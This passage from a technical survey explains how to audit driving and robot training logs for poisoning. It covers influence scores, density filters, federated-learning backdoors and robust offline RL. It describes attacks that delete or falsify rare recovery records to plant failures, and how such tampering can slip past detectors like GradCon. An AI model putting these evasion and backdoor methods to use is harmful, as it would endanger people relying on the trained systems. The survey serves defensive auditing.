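Accuracy on the 888 images fell by almost 27 points, but they make up only 9 per cent of the test set, so they lowered the average by 2.4 points. Accuracy on the remaining images hardly fell. On ImageNet, the strongly influenced images make up only 3 per cent of the test set. The memorised images there also include outliers and mislabelled images, which probably contribute little or nothing to accuracy.

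Few of these test images depend entirely on one training image. In more than 80 per cent of the pairs, the influence is below 0.4, so removing the training image lowers the chance of a correct answer without reducing it to zero. Influences above 0.4 nearly always come from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. An auditor should therefore check that no test skid comes from the same drive or simulated scenario as a training record. Otherwise the policy may seem to rely on a record that merely resembles the test.

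### When several records teach the same thing

The influence of individual records can misrepresent their influence as a group. Suppose a policy can learn a manoeuvre from either of two recorded runs, but always fails at it if both are missing. Removing one run changes nothing, so the formula gives each an influence of zero, even though removing both destroys the behaviour. The subsampling estimator does better here because, when it measures one run, some of the subsamples leave out the other too.

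| Runs that teach the manoeuvre | Exact influence of one run | Influence estimated from 70% subsets | Effect of deleting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.15 misses groups of three or more records, but a lower threshold would produce more false positives. Even at 0.15, when they ran the CIFAR-100 selection twice with 2,000 models each, only about 82 per cent of the pairs from one run appeared in the other.

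The same method works for groups of records. An auditor with 200 named behaviours could train 200 policies, each on a log that lacks a random 30 per cent of the behaviours. Each behaviour would be missing from about 60 of the logs and present in about 140. Testing the behaviours one at a time would take more than 1,000 training runs. However, each log lacks 60 behaviours at once, so two that could replace each other may both be missing. The policy will then seem to depend on each of them more than it does when trained on the actual log. The auditor can confirm the worst cases with the full removal test.

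### Estimating the influence of single demonstrations

Training hundreds of policies is impractical for the largest robot models, so researchers often estimate influence from one trained policy. An influence function calculates how the policy's parameters would shift if one record counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change a chosen measure of performance. *TUCO* explains that the calculation assumes a smooth loss and parameters at a well-defined minimum. Deep networks often violate both conditions. The method also extrapolates from a tiny change in a record's weight to its complete removal, and the extrapolation is larger for 50 records than for one.

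Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply the idea to whole demonstrations and to success at the task. They run the trained policy m times and score each demonstration, in simplified form, as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j\,A_j$$

where R_j is 1 if run j succeeded and −1 if it failed, and A_j is how much extra weight on the demonstration would have raised the log-probability of the actions in that run. A demonstration scores well if it encouraged the actions in successful runs, and badly if it encouraged those in failures.

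In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and one-third picked it up first. The policy always slid it. The researchers then changed how weight was distributed in the bin, and every attempt failed. After they curated the demonstrations by score and retrained, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. In the original data, the more numerous sliding demonstrations had outweighed this better strategy. Two scoring methods that considered how consistent a demonstration looked rated picking up as the lower-quality strategy. An adversary could presumably suppress a minority strategy by deleting some of its demonstrations.

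The effect of removing demonstrations varied widely across simulated tasks. For lifting an object, about 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough to reach the best performance. In a harder task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the compute needed for such estimates from about 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours for a model with billions of parameters. On six real-robot tasks, they compared ways of discarding a third of 720 demonstrations.

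| Demonstrations kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| Two-thirds, chosen at random | 50% |
| The two-thirds with the best influence scores | 68% |

With 25 trials per task, the 18-point gap between the last two rows is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the trials, but the 8-point gain over the full dataset is less certain.

These experiments keep the most helpful demonstrations, whereas an adversary would delete them. They show that the scores help identify which demonstrations matter, but not how far success would fall if the top-scoring ones were removed. An auditor could measure this by deleting the 50 highest-scoring trajectories, retraining, and comparing the resulting policy with one retrained after deleting 50 trajectories at random.

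The scores also depend on what happens in the test runs. Agia and colleagues used 100 runs in simulation and 25 on real robots. If a car skids in one run out of a hundred on average, 25 runs have only a 22 per cent chance of including a skid. Without a skid, the scores reflect only ordinary driving. To score skid recoveries, the auditor has to start the test runs in skids.

Averaging influence over validation cases can hide a rare record's effect even when the tests include the right situation. A recovery that helps in only one of 100 cases keeps a hundredth of its influence in the average. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, avoid this by scoring each recorded step by its largest influence on any validation step. But selecting individual steps by score gave them too many grasping moments and too few reaching movements, so they average the scores over each trajectory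 and keep or drop it whole. In a run of 600 steps, that average would dilute a recovery of 30 steps by a factor of 20, so scoring recoveries as separate segments would suit an auditor better.

Influence rankings can also add little to a count of each user's corrections. In Pathak and Krishna's experiments, the logs identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85 to 95 per cent of runs. But with six users whose preferences were random, the ranking of who had shaped a behaviour agreed only weakly with the true ranking, and counting corrections did just as well. Using influence scores to draw up a shortlist for the removal test is safer than relying on them alone.

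A smaller model can help with the shortlist. Feldman and Zhang found that networks with different designs but similar accuracy memorised similar images, and Agia and colleagues improved a large general-purpose robot model with data selected using small policies. The final test should still use the model the developer intends to deploy, because a large pretrained model may already be able to handle a situation that a small one can learn only from the log.

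### Which small groups are easiest to harm?

Some small groups are much easier for an adversary to harm than others. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an adversary who wants a classifier to fail on one subpopulation and work normally on everything else. The adversary can only add examples and sees neither the training data nor the trained model, but has similar data from the same source and enough computing power to train a comparable model. The simplest version of the attack adds examples from the chosen group with wrong labels.

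On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 126 added images raised the error rate on one subpopulation to 74 per cent, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. In a face recognition dataset, 29 images increased the error on one subpopulation by 50 per cent. The attack causes errors on ordinary inputs, so unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. Each figure is for a single subpopulation, and others may be much harder to harm.

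Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no defence can prevent such attacks. The proof concerns models that make local decisions, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. If false examples outnumber genuine ones around a skid, nothing elsewhere in the log can correct such a model. The proof doesn't cover models that generalise from small slides to a full skid. Neural networks do this to some extent, so the theorem suggests that isolated groups are vulnerable but doesn't rule out defending a driving policy.

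In 2023, Evan Rose, Fnu Suya and David Evans studied why some subpopulations are easier to attack than others. On simulated datasets where the classes overlapped, the degree of overlap mattered most. Where the classes were well separated, the difficulty depended more on the particular subpopulation, including its position relative to the rest of the data. A subpopulation was much easier to attack if a model could misclassify it and still fit the other clean data almost as well.

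For a driving log, we can ask what else a policy would have to get wrong to fail in a skid. If braking hard on ice contradicts nothing in the other 9,900 trajectories, a few false records may be enough to teach it. Steering the wrong way on a wet bend would contradict thousands of small corrections, so it would be hard to teach even if the log held as few full skids on wet bends as on ice. A larger network may be easier to attack because it has more capacity to treat a small group of records as an exception without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

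The removal test doesn't fully measure this weakness. If records of small slides already teach the policy to countersteer, deleting all 100 recoveries may do no harm, but replacing countersteering with hard braking in those 100 records could still teach it to brake. An auditor worried about distortion should therefore also run a version of the test that falsifies the actions in part of the group instead of deleting the records. As a control, the auditor should falsify the same number of actions in randomly chosen runs.

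## Screening records by density

An auditor can use the removal test and its falsified version to find which behaviours an adversary could damage, but not whether anyone has damaged them. To look for tampering in the log, the auditor can run a density filter, which scores each record by how common its kind is and sets aside those with the lowest scores. The filter takes little compute and finds careless tampering, but it can make a targeted attack worse because honest records of rare behaviour also get low scores and may be set aside.

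### Scoring the records

The filter needs each record as a list of numbers, such as the speed, rotation and steering angle during a run. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes the basic idea, which is to estimate the probability density of the data and flag any point where that density is low.

The simplest score is the distance from a record to, say, its tenth nearest neighbour. A large distance means that few similar records exist. A kernel estimate instead puts a small bump over every record and adds up the bumps:

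$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n\,h^{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here n is the number of records, D the number of readings in each, h the width of the bumps and K their shape. Two kinds of neural network can also screen records. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The rebuilding error serves as the score, because the network learns mostly from common records and tends to rebuild rare ones badly. A normalising flow reversibly transforms the data into a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, with a density that software can calculate exactly.

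All these scores become less reliable as the number of readings grows. Suppose one region is 100 times sparser than another, and records are spread evenly within each. In three dimensions, nearest neighbours in the sparser region are 4.6 times as far apart. In 17 dimensions, the number of readings in a Walker2D state, they are only 31 per cent farther apart.

The choice of variables can reverse the ranking of records by density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that expressing the same data in different variables changes the density values. Suppose the density of records is 0.02 per m/s at a speed of 10 m/s and 0.04 at 30 m/s, so the slower speed looks rarer. If the auditor replaces speed with braking distance, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s², the densities become 0.010 and 0.007 per metre, and the faster speed looks rarer.

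Rebuilding error partly measures how complicated a record is. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, trained an autoencoder on photographs of cars, then tested it on pairs of new photographs, one of a car and one of another object. The car had the larger error in about 65 per cent of the pairs. A record of a skid with many abrupt changes might have a large error for the same reason, even if the log contains many skids.

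Finally, the auditor sets a threshold. It could be a fixed share of the log, the number of records that staff have time to inspect, or a score that 99 per cent of some trusted data pass. When false records are rare, a filter can flag more honest records than false ones. In a log of 10,000 trajectories with 50 false ones, a filter that flags 90 per cent of false trajectories and 1 per cent of honest ones will flag 45 false trajectories and about 100 honest ones. Those 100 could include nearly every skid recovery, because the 1 per cent is an average over all honest driving.

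### What a filter catches

Density filters are good at finding impossible or isolated data, such as a speed of 900 km/h, a batch of runs recorded in the wrong units, or a single inserted run that resembles nothing else. They also work well against random noise.

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, added noise to about 20 per cent of the states and, independently, about 20 per cent of the actions in 10,000 steps of a simulated robot arm picking up an object. A behaviour cloner trained on the noisy data succeeded 44 per cent of the time. They then filtered the data, trained diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise) on the steps that passed, and used the models to repair most of the others. Success rose to 91 per cent. In a separate comparison, choosing the "clean" half at random and repairing the rest gave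 only 51 per cent, so most of the gain depended on the filter.

Chen, Yong and Sun recognised that a filter could discard the moment of grasping, which takes few steps but is essential to the task. They therefore used the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. A rare record passes if it belongs to a compact group of similar ones. Combining this score with an autoencoder gave 92 per cent success, compared with 86 per cent for reconstruction error alone.

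The result depended heavily on the share of states and actions that the filter treated as clean.

| Share treated as clean | Success after repair |
|---|---|
| 90% | 54% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 3% |

About 80 per cent of the states and actions were clean, so a perfect ranking would have let the researchers keep 80 per cent without any noise. Keeping 50 per cent worked much better, which suggests that many noisy values had ordinary scores. Below 50 per cent, the filter may have begun to remove the grasping steps, or may have left too little data to train the repair models. An auditor who tightened the threshold slightly to be safe could ruin the policy.

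### How a filter can complete an attack

Suppose an adversary alters 50 of the 100 skid recoveries in the driving log so that they look like ordinary driving. The 50 unaltered recoveries are now the rarest records. An auditor who drops the 100 lowest-density trajectories removes all 50 of them, along with 50 other unusual runs. Every altered record stays in the log, and no unaltered skid recoveries remain.

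The table assumes that skid recoveries always have the lowest scores.

| Trajectories dropped | Honest recoveries left, clean log | Honest recoveries left, altered log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a strict filter can cause all the damage without an adversary. With a threshold of 50, the attack reduces the number of examples in the log from 50 to none.

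A fixed density threshold doesn't solve the problem. A kernel estimate adds up nearby records, so removing half of the recoveries roughly halves the density around those that remain. A threshold at 70 per cent of their original density would pass all 100 recoveries before the attack and reject the remaining 50 afterwards.

The local outlier factor would do better here. If it uses 20 neighbours and the genuine recoveries resemble one another, most of each recovery's neighbours are other recoveries, so its score looks normal. The method would still flag the single recovery on ice with a trailer, and it would pass a compact group of 50 false recoveries as readily as a group of genuine ones.

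Density also doesn't show which of two rare actions is right, because useful and harmful records can be equally unusual. If the adversary replaces countersteering with hard braking in 60 recoveries, the unaltered recoveries are rarer than the poisoned ones, so the filter drops the unaltered ones first.

A density filter cannot score deleted records. If an adversary deletes 50 of 100 recoveries, the filter can only make the remaining 50 look more suspicious.

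Checking readings one at a time misses records whose values are each common but rarely occur together. Zhao and colleagues exploited this gap with their trigger. For a car, a high speed and a large steering angle are both normal, but not together. Checking every pair of readings would catch this case, and 17 readings make only 136 pairs, but an adversary could use three values that are unusual only when all three occur together.

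Poisoned records are even harder to spot in totals for whole runs. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the researchers planted backdoors in driving data and plotted each run's total reward against its total cost. The poisoned datasets looked almost the same as the clean one, except among runs with low reward and low cost. Poisoned runs tended to fall there because they were much shorter than normal ones. Plotting the length of each run might have revealed more.

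### The GradCon test

The main evidence that the rare-pattern attack escapes detection comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested it against GradCon, a detector that Kwon and colleagues designed for images. GradCon trains an autoencoder only on normal images and encourages their gradients to point in similar directions. It then scores a new image by its reconstruction error and by how far its gradient departs from the usual direction.

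Zhou and colleagues altered 5 per cent of each log and applied GradCon to three of the robot tasks. The table gives the averages. Precision is the share of flagged records that are positives (normally the altered ones), recall is the share of positives that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Log | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.6% | 24.7% | 12.0% |
| Altered | 7.8% | 24.8% | 12.5% |

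If the positives in the altered logs are the altered steps, GradCon flagged about 16 per cent of all steps. In a log of a million steps, it would flag about 159,000, of which some 12,400 would be altered, and it would miss about 37,600 other altered steps. Flagging the same number at random would find about 8,000 altered steps.

The figures for the clean logs are puzzling, because a clean log contains no altered steps to find. Zhou and colleagues may have scored the same rare steps before and after altering them. If so, GradCon rated rare steps as slightly unusual, and the alteration made no difference. If the attack had made them look common, GradCon should have flagged fewer of them afterwards. The lack of change would fit the earlier suspicion that small shifts move a step into a different group without changing the behaviour much.

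Some of the F1 scores also don't match the reported precision and recall. For the clean Half-Cheetah log, a precision of 7.9 per cent and a recall of 24.1 per cent give an F1 of 11.9 per cent, but Zhou and colleagues report 13.5 per cent.

They call the attack almost undetectable and contrast the 12.5 per cent with GradCon's F1 of over 87 per cent on other data. The 87 per cent appears to come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Kwon and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.967 when 10 per cent of the test images were outliers and 0.871 when half were. They probably counted normal images as the positives, in which case the two scores measure different things. An F1 for finding outliers would usually fall as outliers became rarer, whereas with normal images as the positives, calling every image normal would already give 0.947 with 10 per cent outliers.

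GradCon's own results varied greatly between image collections. The table shows how often each detector gives an outlier a more suspicious score than a normal image, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimate | 0.814 | 0.610 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.970 | 0.583 |
| GradCon | 0.973 | 0.664 |

GradCon struggles to tell frogs from lorries in images, so it may be unsuited to joint angles and speeds. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it, or whether they trained it on data known to be clean, which an auditor with a suspect log might not have. They tested no other detector. The failure of one way of using GradCon against this attack is weak evidence about how well filters designed for trajectories would work.

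### When a defence rejects honest people with unusual data

The drawback of filtering out rare data became clear some years earlier in federated learning, where many people, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the changed model to a server, which averages the copies. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which make the shared model fail on valid inputs that are very unlikely to occur in the training or test data.

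Wang and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, or sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. They found that such attacks could succeed when only 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients were adversarial. They also suggested that attackers use a density model to measure how unusual each candidate example looks, and keep the rare ones. The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the same images with correct labels, though it still worked fairly well when they held half of them.

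One of the defences Wang and colleagues tested, Krum, accepts the client model closest to the others, which amounts to screening clients by density. They gave some of the Southwest images to the attacker and some, correctly labelled, to ten honest clients. Krum never selected a model from the attacker or from any of these ten clients. Multi-Krum, a variant that accepts several models, occasionally selected one of their models, but only when several of the honest clients with Southwest images took part in the same round. A local outlier factor likewise spares rare records that have similar neighbours.

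In a further test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum blocked the attacker but also rejected this client, and the shared model then did badly on WOW planes. Without Krum, the model learned from the honest client but also acquired the backdoor. An attacker who kept the changes to the model small could still get past Krum, and the attack then became stronger because Krum had discarded the honest models.

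Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, measured the drawbacks of another defence, which reverses the combined change to each parameter unless enough clients agree on its direction. One of the ten clients was an attacker, and the others had either fairly similar or very different mixes of images. The table shows each result without and with the defence.

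| Images and clients | Backdoor success | Gap between best and worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, similar clients | 64% → 0.5% | 29 → 32 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, different clients | 77% → 0.4% | 34 → 52 points |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 90% → 20% | 35 → 46 points |
| CIFAR-10, different clients | 91% → 30% | 57 → 90 points |

The defence widened the gap between classes much more when clients had different data. In the last row, average accuracy also fell from 72 to 57 per cent. A firm that pools driving logs from many regions could face the same problem, because a filter that favours agreement might reject the only provider whose logs include snow.

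### Is a hidden backdoor impossible to find?

Wang and colleagues also make three theoretical claims about how hard it is to prevent or find backdoors, all of which need strong assumptions.

They prove that if tiny changes to inputs can fool a network, then a small change to its parameters can plant a backdoor. Preventing every backdoor is therefore at least as hard as preventing such errors, which remains an open problem. The proof covers fully connected networks and requires some layer to represent every example independently of all the others. Such a layer needs at least as many units as there are examples, which would be 6 million for the driving log.

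The second claim is that deciding whether a network agrees with a known correct labelling on every possible input is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The check may still be fast for some networks.

The third claim uses a specially constructed network whose backdoor occupies an exponentially small part of the input space. When inputs are spread evenly, methods that search by following gradients will almost certainly miss it. (The region in their proof sketch, where the average coordinate is at least one half, actually covers half of the space. Raising the cut-off to three-quarters would make it as small as the claim requires.)

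All three claims are about a finished model. An auditor of a dataset can inspect the records, and anyone can see that a photograph of a plane labelled "truck" is mislabelled. The theory therefore doesn't rule out finding tampered records, but it suggests that testing the trained policy can't replace examining the log.

### Detectors for whole trajectories

Scoring each step separately ignores what happened just before and after it. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model on short windows of a trajectory and use it to estimate how much noise the middle step contains. They flag steps with a large estimate, train a second model on the rest, and use it to repair the flagged ones.

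Checking each step against its neighbours could reveal a partly altered skid, because an ordinary-looking step would sit between steps in which the car is spinning. Zhou and colleagues also suggest checking sequences for consistency as a defence against their attack. If an adversary changes one speed reading in the driving log from 51 to 49 km/h, the car appears to lose 2 km/h in a tenth of a second and regain it in the next, the same rate as going from 0 to 100 km/h in five seconds. If the recorded accelerator position doesn't match, the step should be inspected. An adversary could avoid detection by rewriting the whole run consistently, though that usually requires changing more readings.

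Liu, Yang and colleagues tested random noise and noise optimised to lower a policy's value estimates. Neither is designed to make rare behaviour look common, so the experiments do not show whether their detector would find the rare-pattern attack.

Removing exactly the corrupted steps, as a perfect filter would, did not let the learners fully recover, particularly when they trained on only a tenth of the data. Methods that learn from whole sequences did badly because the trajectories now had gaps. Repairing the steps worked about as well as perfect filtering for learners that use single transitions, and much better for those that use sequences.

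Repairing flagged records can also erase rare behaviour from the data. If the filter wrongly flags unpoisoned records of skids, a repair model trained mostly on ordinary driving could change them into records of ordinary driving. The result would look much like that of a successful rare-pattern attack, and a record count would not reveal the change because the log would stay the same length.

Other recent detectors monitor a robot while it works. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes one built from at most a few dozen expert runs, half of which are used to set the thresholds. A second stage uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to separate likely failures from harmless oddities. An auditor could likewise first find unusual records and then check whether the behaviour in them is wrong. But small trusted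 sets are a poor basis for thresholds on rare events, because a few dozen ordinary runs will probably contain no skids.

*ARMADA* (2025) lists several tools for curating robot data before training, including SCIZOR, which removes redundant and poor-quality data, and DemInf, which scores data quality by mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. These tools are meant to improve data of mixed quality, and doing this well would not show that they can resist an adversary who knows how they work.

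### Reviewing records before removing them

Many of these problems arise because the filter deletes records automatically. A person could instead watch the 100 flagged trajectories in less than two hours, at one minute each, and keep the legitimate recoveries in the log. The reviewer may also notice that half of the expected recoveries are missing.

The 50 altered runs won't be among the flagged ones, however, so the reviewer should also watch some ordinary-looking trajectories. A random sample of 100 has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one altered run. To recognise one, the reviewer needs evidence that the adversary left unaltered. A video of a spinning car contradicts sensor readings that show steady driving, but a shift of a few per cent in the readings would be hard to see without a consistency check.

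As with counting, comparing the log with a trusted reference set can help the auditor detect missing records. Dividing the reference set's density by the log's shows that the log has too few skids, rather than marking the remaining skids as suspicious. A small random reference set may contain hardly any skids, so the auditor should add some deliberately and record how often skids occur in normal use.

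An auditor can also reduce the weight of doubtful records instead of deleting them. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small vetted reference set to choose the weights. If the auditor halves the weight of 50 honest recoveries, they count for about as much in an average as 25 at full weight. This loses some of their influence, but the learner can still use the examples, and the auditor can restore their full weight after checking them.

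## Training on suspect data and testing the result

After counting, screening and removal tests, an auditor may still suspect a log without knowing which records are false. The developer can then use a training method that limits the harm from false records. But many of these methods discount rare records as they do false ones, and none can restore a behaviour that was deleted from the log. The developer may also need new data, and should in any case test the policy in the rare situations.

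### What robust training can guarantee

As well as their lower bounds, Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that tolerates some false records. It works backwards from the last step of a run. At each step, it adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of the next state and fits these sums with a robust regression, which limits the pull of a small share of false records. If the data cover every state and action, the loss due to corruption is at most of order

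$$\frac{H^{3}e}{\xi}$$

where e is the adversary's share of the records, H the number of steps in a run and ξ the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes coverage. (This form assumes that the noise in the rewards is small compared with H.) For a learner with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, ξ is the share of the data in the least-recorded pair. The ratio e/ξ is then the local contamination rate when the adversary spends the whole budget there.

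The algorithm does not need to know e, but the bound is uninformative once e exceeds ξ, because the adversary can then falsify every record of the rarest pair. Long runs make the condition much stricter. No policy can lose more than about H, so the bound is informative only if e/ξ is below roughly 1/H². With the driving log's 600 steps per run, the limit is about one false record for every 360,000 records of the rarest pair. The log has only 3,000 steps of skid recovery, so a single false record there would exceed it. The real loss may be far smaller, since the lower bound grows only in proportion to H.

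Few logs cover everything. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues use pessimism, subtracting a penalty that allows for false records as well as for small numbers. With separate estimates, the part that allows for false records is roughly

$$H\sqrt{\frac{e}{p}}$$

where p is the pair's share of the data. The developer has to supply an upper limit for e, and without full coverage no method can avoid this, as the earlier example with two actions showed. Signatures sometimes provide a limit. If valid signatures from the time of recording cover 9,800 of 10,000 trajectories, anyone who tampered with the log later can have altered at most 200, or 2 per cent.

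With this penalty and enough data, the learner comes close to the best policy that the data cover, apart from a loss that grows with the square root of e. Cutting the budget to a hundredth cuts the bound on this loss only to a tenth. In the earlier example of 100 state-action pairs and 50 false records in 10,000, the corruption part of the bound is about eight times the largest possible loss, even for a run of one step. The theorem describes how losses scale, but it can't be used to certify a particular policy. It also compares the learner only with policies that the data cover. If an adversary deletes every recovery, those policies don't include any that countersteer.

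### When pessimism avoids the safe action

The toy log of 2,000 records contained 10 examples of countersteering in a skid and 20 of hard braking. Suppose every countersteer scored 0.9 and every instance of hard braking scored 0.4, and the learner subtracts one over the square root of the number of records.

| Countersteering records left | Countersteering after penalty | Braking after penalty | Learner's choice |
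|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.18 | Countersteer |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | Countersteer |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Countersteer |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.18 | Brake |

An adversary who deletes nine records makes the learner brake, although the remaining countersteer is genuine and nothing in the log contradicts it.

Allowing for false records can have a similar effect even when nobody has tampered with the log. Suppose the developer applies only the corruption penalty, with H equal to 1, and assumes that an adversary may have changed five records. Countersteering then scores 0.19. The estimate for braking is negative, so the algorithm raises it to zero, and the learner still countersteers. If the developer assumes ten false records, both actions score zero, and the learner must choose one with no reason to prefer either. This tie is reasonable if all ten countersteering records might be false.

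Pessimism works well where the policy can avoid unfamiliar situations. Because the learner's estimate for an action depends on what could follow it, low estimates for skids also lower its estimates for driving fast on ice, and the car may slow down. Pessimism doesn't help once the car is skidding. If the only well-recorded response is the one for ordinary roads, the learner will favour it even where it causes a crash. A developer who relies on pessimism should look for situations in which the usual action is dangerous and supply verified examples for them.

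### Giving uncertain records less weight

A developer can also reduce the influence of uncertain records while fitting the model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, divide each record's squared error by

$$\sigma^{2} = \max\left(1,\ \frac{U}{\alpha}\right)$$

where α is a setting and U the record's uncertainty. U measures how much two candidate models can disagree about the record, relative to their disagreement over the whole log. Since that total depends on the weights, the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they settle.

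When each pair is estimated separately, U starts at about one over the square root of the number of similar records. If α is 0.02, the records of a pair with 10,000 records keep their full weight. For a pair with 100 records, each record's weight falls to a fifth after the first round and falls further in later rounds.

The weight depends only on the state and action, so a false reward for countersteering in a skid gets the same weight as a genuine one. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, equal weights leave the average for that pair unchanged. Weighting changes the estimates when many kinds of record share one model, because it stops false rewards in a rare region from distorting the estimates elsewhere. In the driving example, this would protect the estimates for ordinary driving from the skid records but do little to improve the estimates for skids.

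Ye and colleagues prove that the loss grows in proportion to the total corruption instead of its square root. At a budget of 0.5 per cent, the square root is 14 times as large as the budget. The proof assumes that the corruption level is known and, for the simplest form of the result, that the log covers all the possibilities well. They also measure corruption by its effect on rewards and next-step values, so their budget is not quite comparable with the one in the square-root result.

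Ye and colleagues' practical version trains an ensemble of ten networks and uses the spread of their estimates as the uncertainty. Over 12 combinations of simulated robot and corruption, its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method with equal weights. Two Half-Cheetah settings account for more than half of the gain. Ye and colleagues tune α by experiment instead of deriving it from a known budget. That is easy on a simulator, but a developer who tunes α to maximise average return could unknowingly choose a value that sacrifices rare behaviour.

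### Practical algorithms and the corruption they faced

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared learners on robot logs after corrupting 30 per cent of the steps. They altered states, actions, rewards or next states, one kind at a time. The table gives average drops in score relative to clean data, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

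| Learner | Score, random noise | Loss, random noise | Loss, optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | 0.4% | 13% |
| EDAC | 24 | 69% | 71% |
| MSG | 17 | 62% | 70% |
| CQL | 36 | 42% | 67% |
| IQL | 44 | 31% | 46% |
| RIQL | 60 | 17% | 22% |

EDAC and MSG, which use ensembles to make pessimistic estimates, lost the most performance. Behaviour cloning lost almost none but scored poorly from the start. Half of the settings changed only rewards or next states, which behaviour cloning ignores. Random noise in the actions tends to average out, but the errors do not when an adversary replaces countersteering with hard braking, because every false record pushes in the same direction.

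Implicit Q-learning (IQL) copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. Yang and colleagues made three changes to it to produce a robust version, RIQL. They rescaled the states so that readings with large values don't dominate. They replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once the error is large, so an error of 10 might count as 9.5 instead of 50. Finally, they trained several value networks and used one of the lower estimates, which lowers the estimate for records on which the networks disagree. Of the three changes, the Huber loss contributed most.

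The "adversarial" tests do not target rare behaviour. When altering states or actions, Yang and colleagues picked steps at random, then used a trained agent's value estimates to find the most harmful change of up to one standard deviation. In the driving log, such an attack on 30 per cent of steps would alter about 900 of the 3,000 recovery steps and leave 2,100 genuine ones. An adversary who targeted the recoveries could falsify a majority of them with 1,501 changes, about 1,200 times fewer than the random attack would make across the whole log. RIQL's good results at 30 per cent therefore don't show that it would withstand a targeted attack at 0.03 per cent.

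*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which estimates a distribution of future rewards for each record instead of a single value. TRACER gives less weight to records whose distribution has high entropy, meaning a wide spread. A record gets 37 per cent as much weight as one whose entropy is one unit lower.

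With 30 per cent corruption in all four parts of the records at once, TRACER scored 24.5 on average and RIQL 20.3. When only one part was corrupt, TRACER scored 61.1 and RIQL 60.0 under random noise, and 58.1 and 56.2 under optimised changes. These last two differences are small for a test with four random seeds.

TRACER assumes that corrupted data produce more uncertainty than clean data. Its developers tested this by repeatedly comparing 32 corrupted steps with 32 clean ones, and the corrupted steps tended to have higher average entropy. They did not separately test rare honest steps, which could also have high entropy because the model has few examples from which to learn their value. If an adversary falsifies most skid recoveries in the same way, the genuine ones may look more suspicious than the false ones, as they may with density filters.

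Later papers changed the learning method more than the tests. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) treats learning as sequence prediction and corrects data during training. The correction could turn rare clean steps into common ones, as with the repair models discussed earlier. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) trains the policy on the log, then lets it keep learning by acting. Its tests of the offline stage add noise to randomly chosen steps.

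*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) looks for network parameters that still work well when shifted slightly. It uses 30 per cent corruption, with either random noise or optimised changes. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20 to 40 per cent of recorded actions with random ones. Its method did best at every level of corruption on a cube task, but in a maze an older method, ReBRAC, did better until corruption reached 40 per cent.

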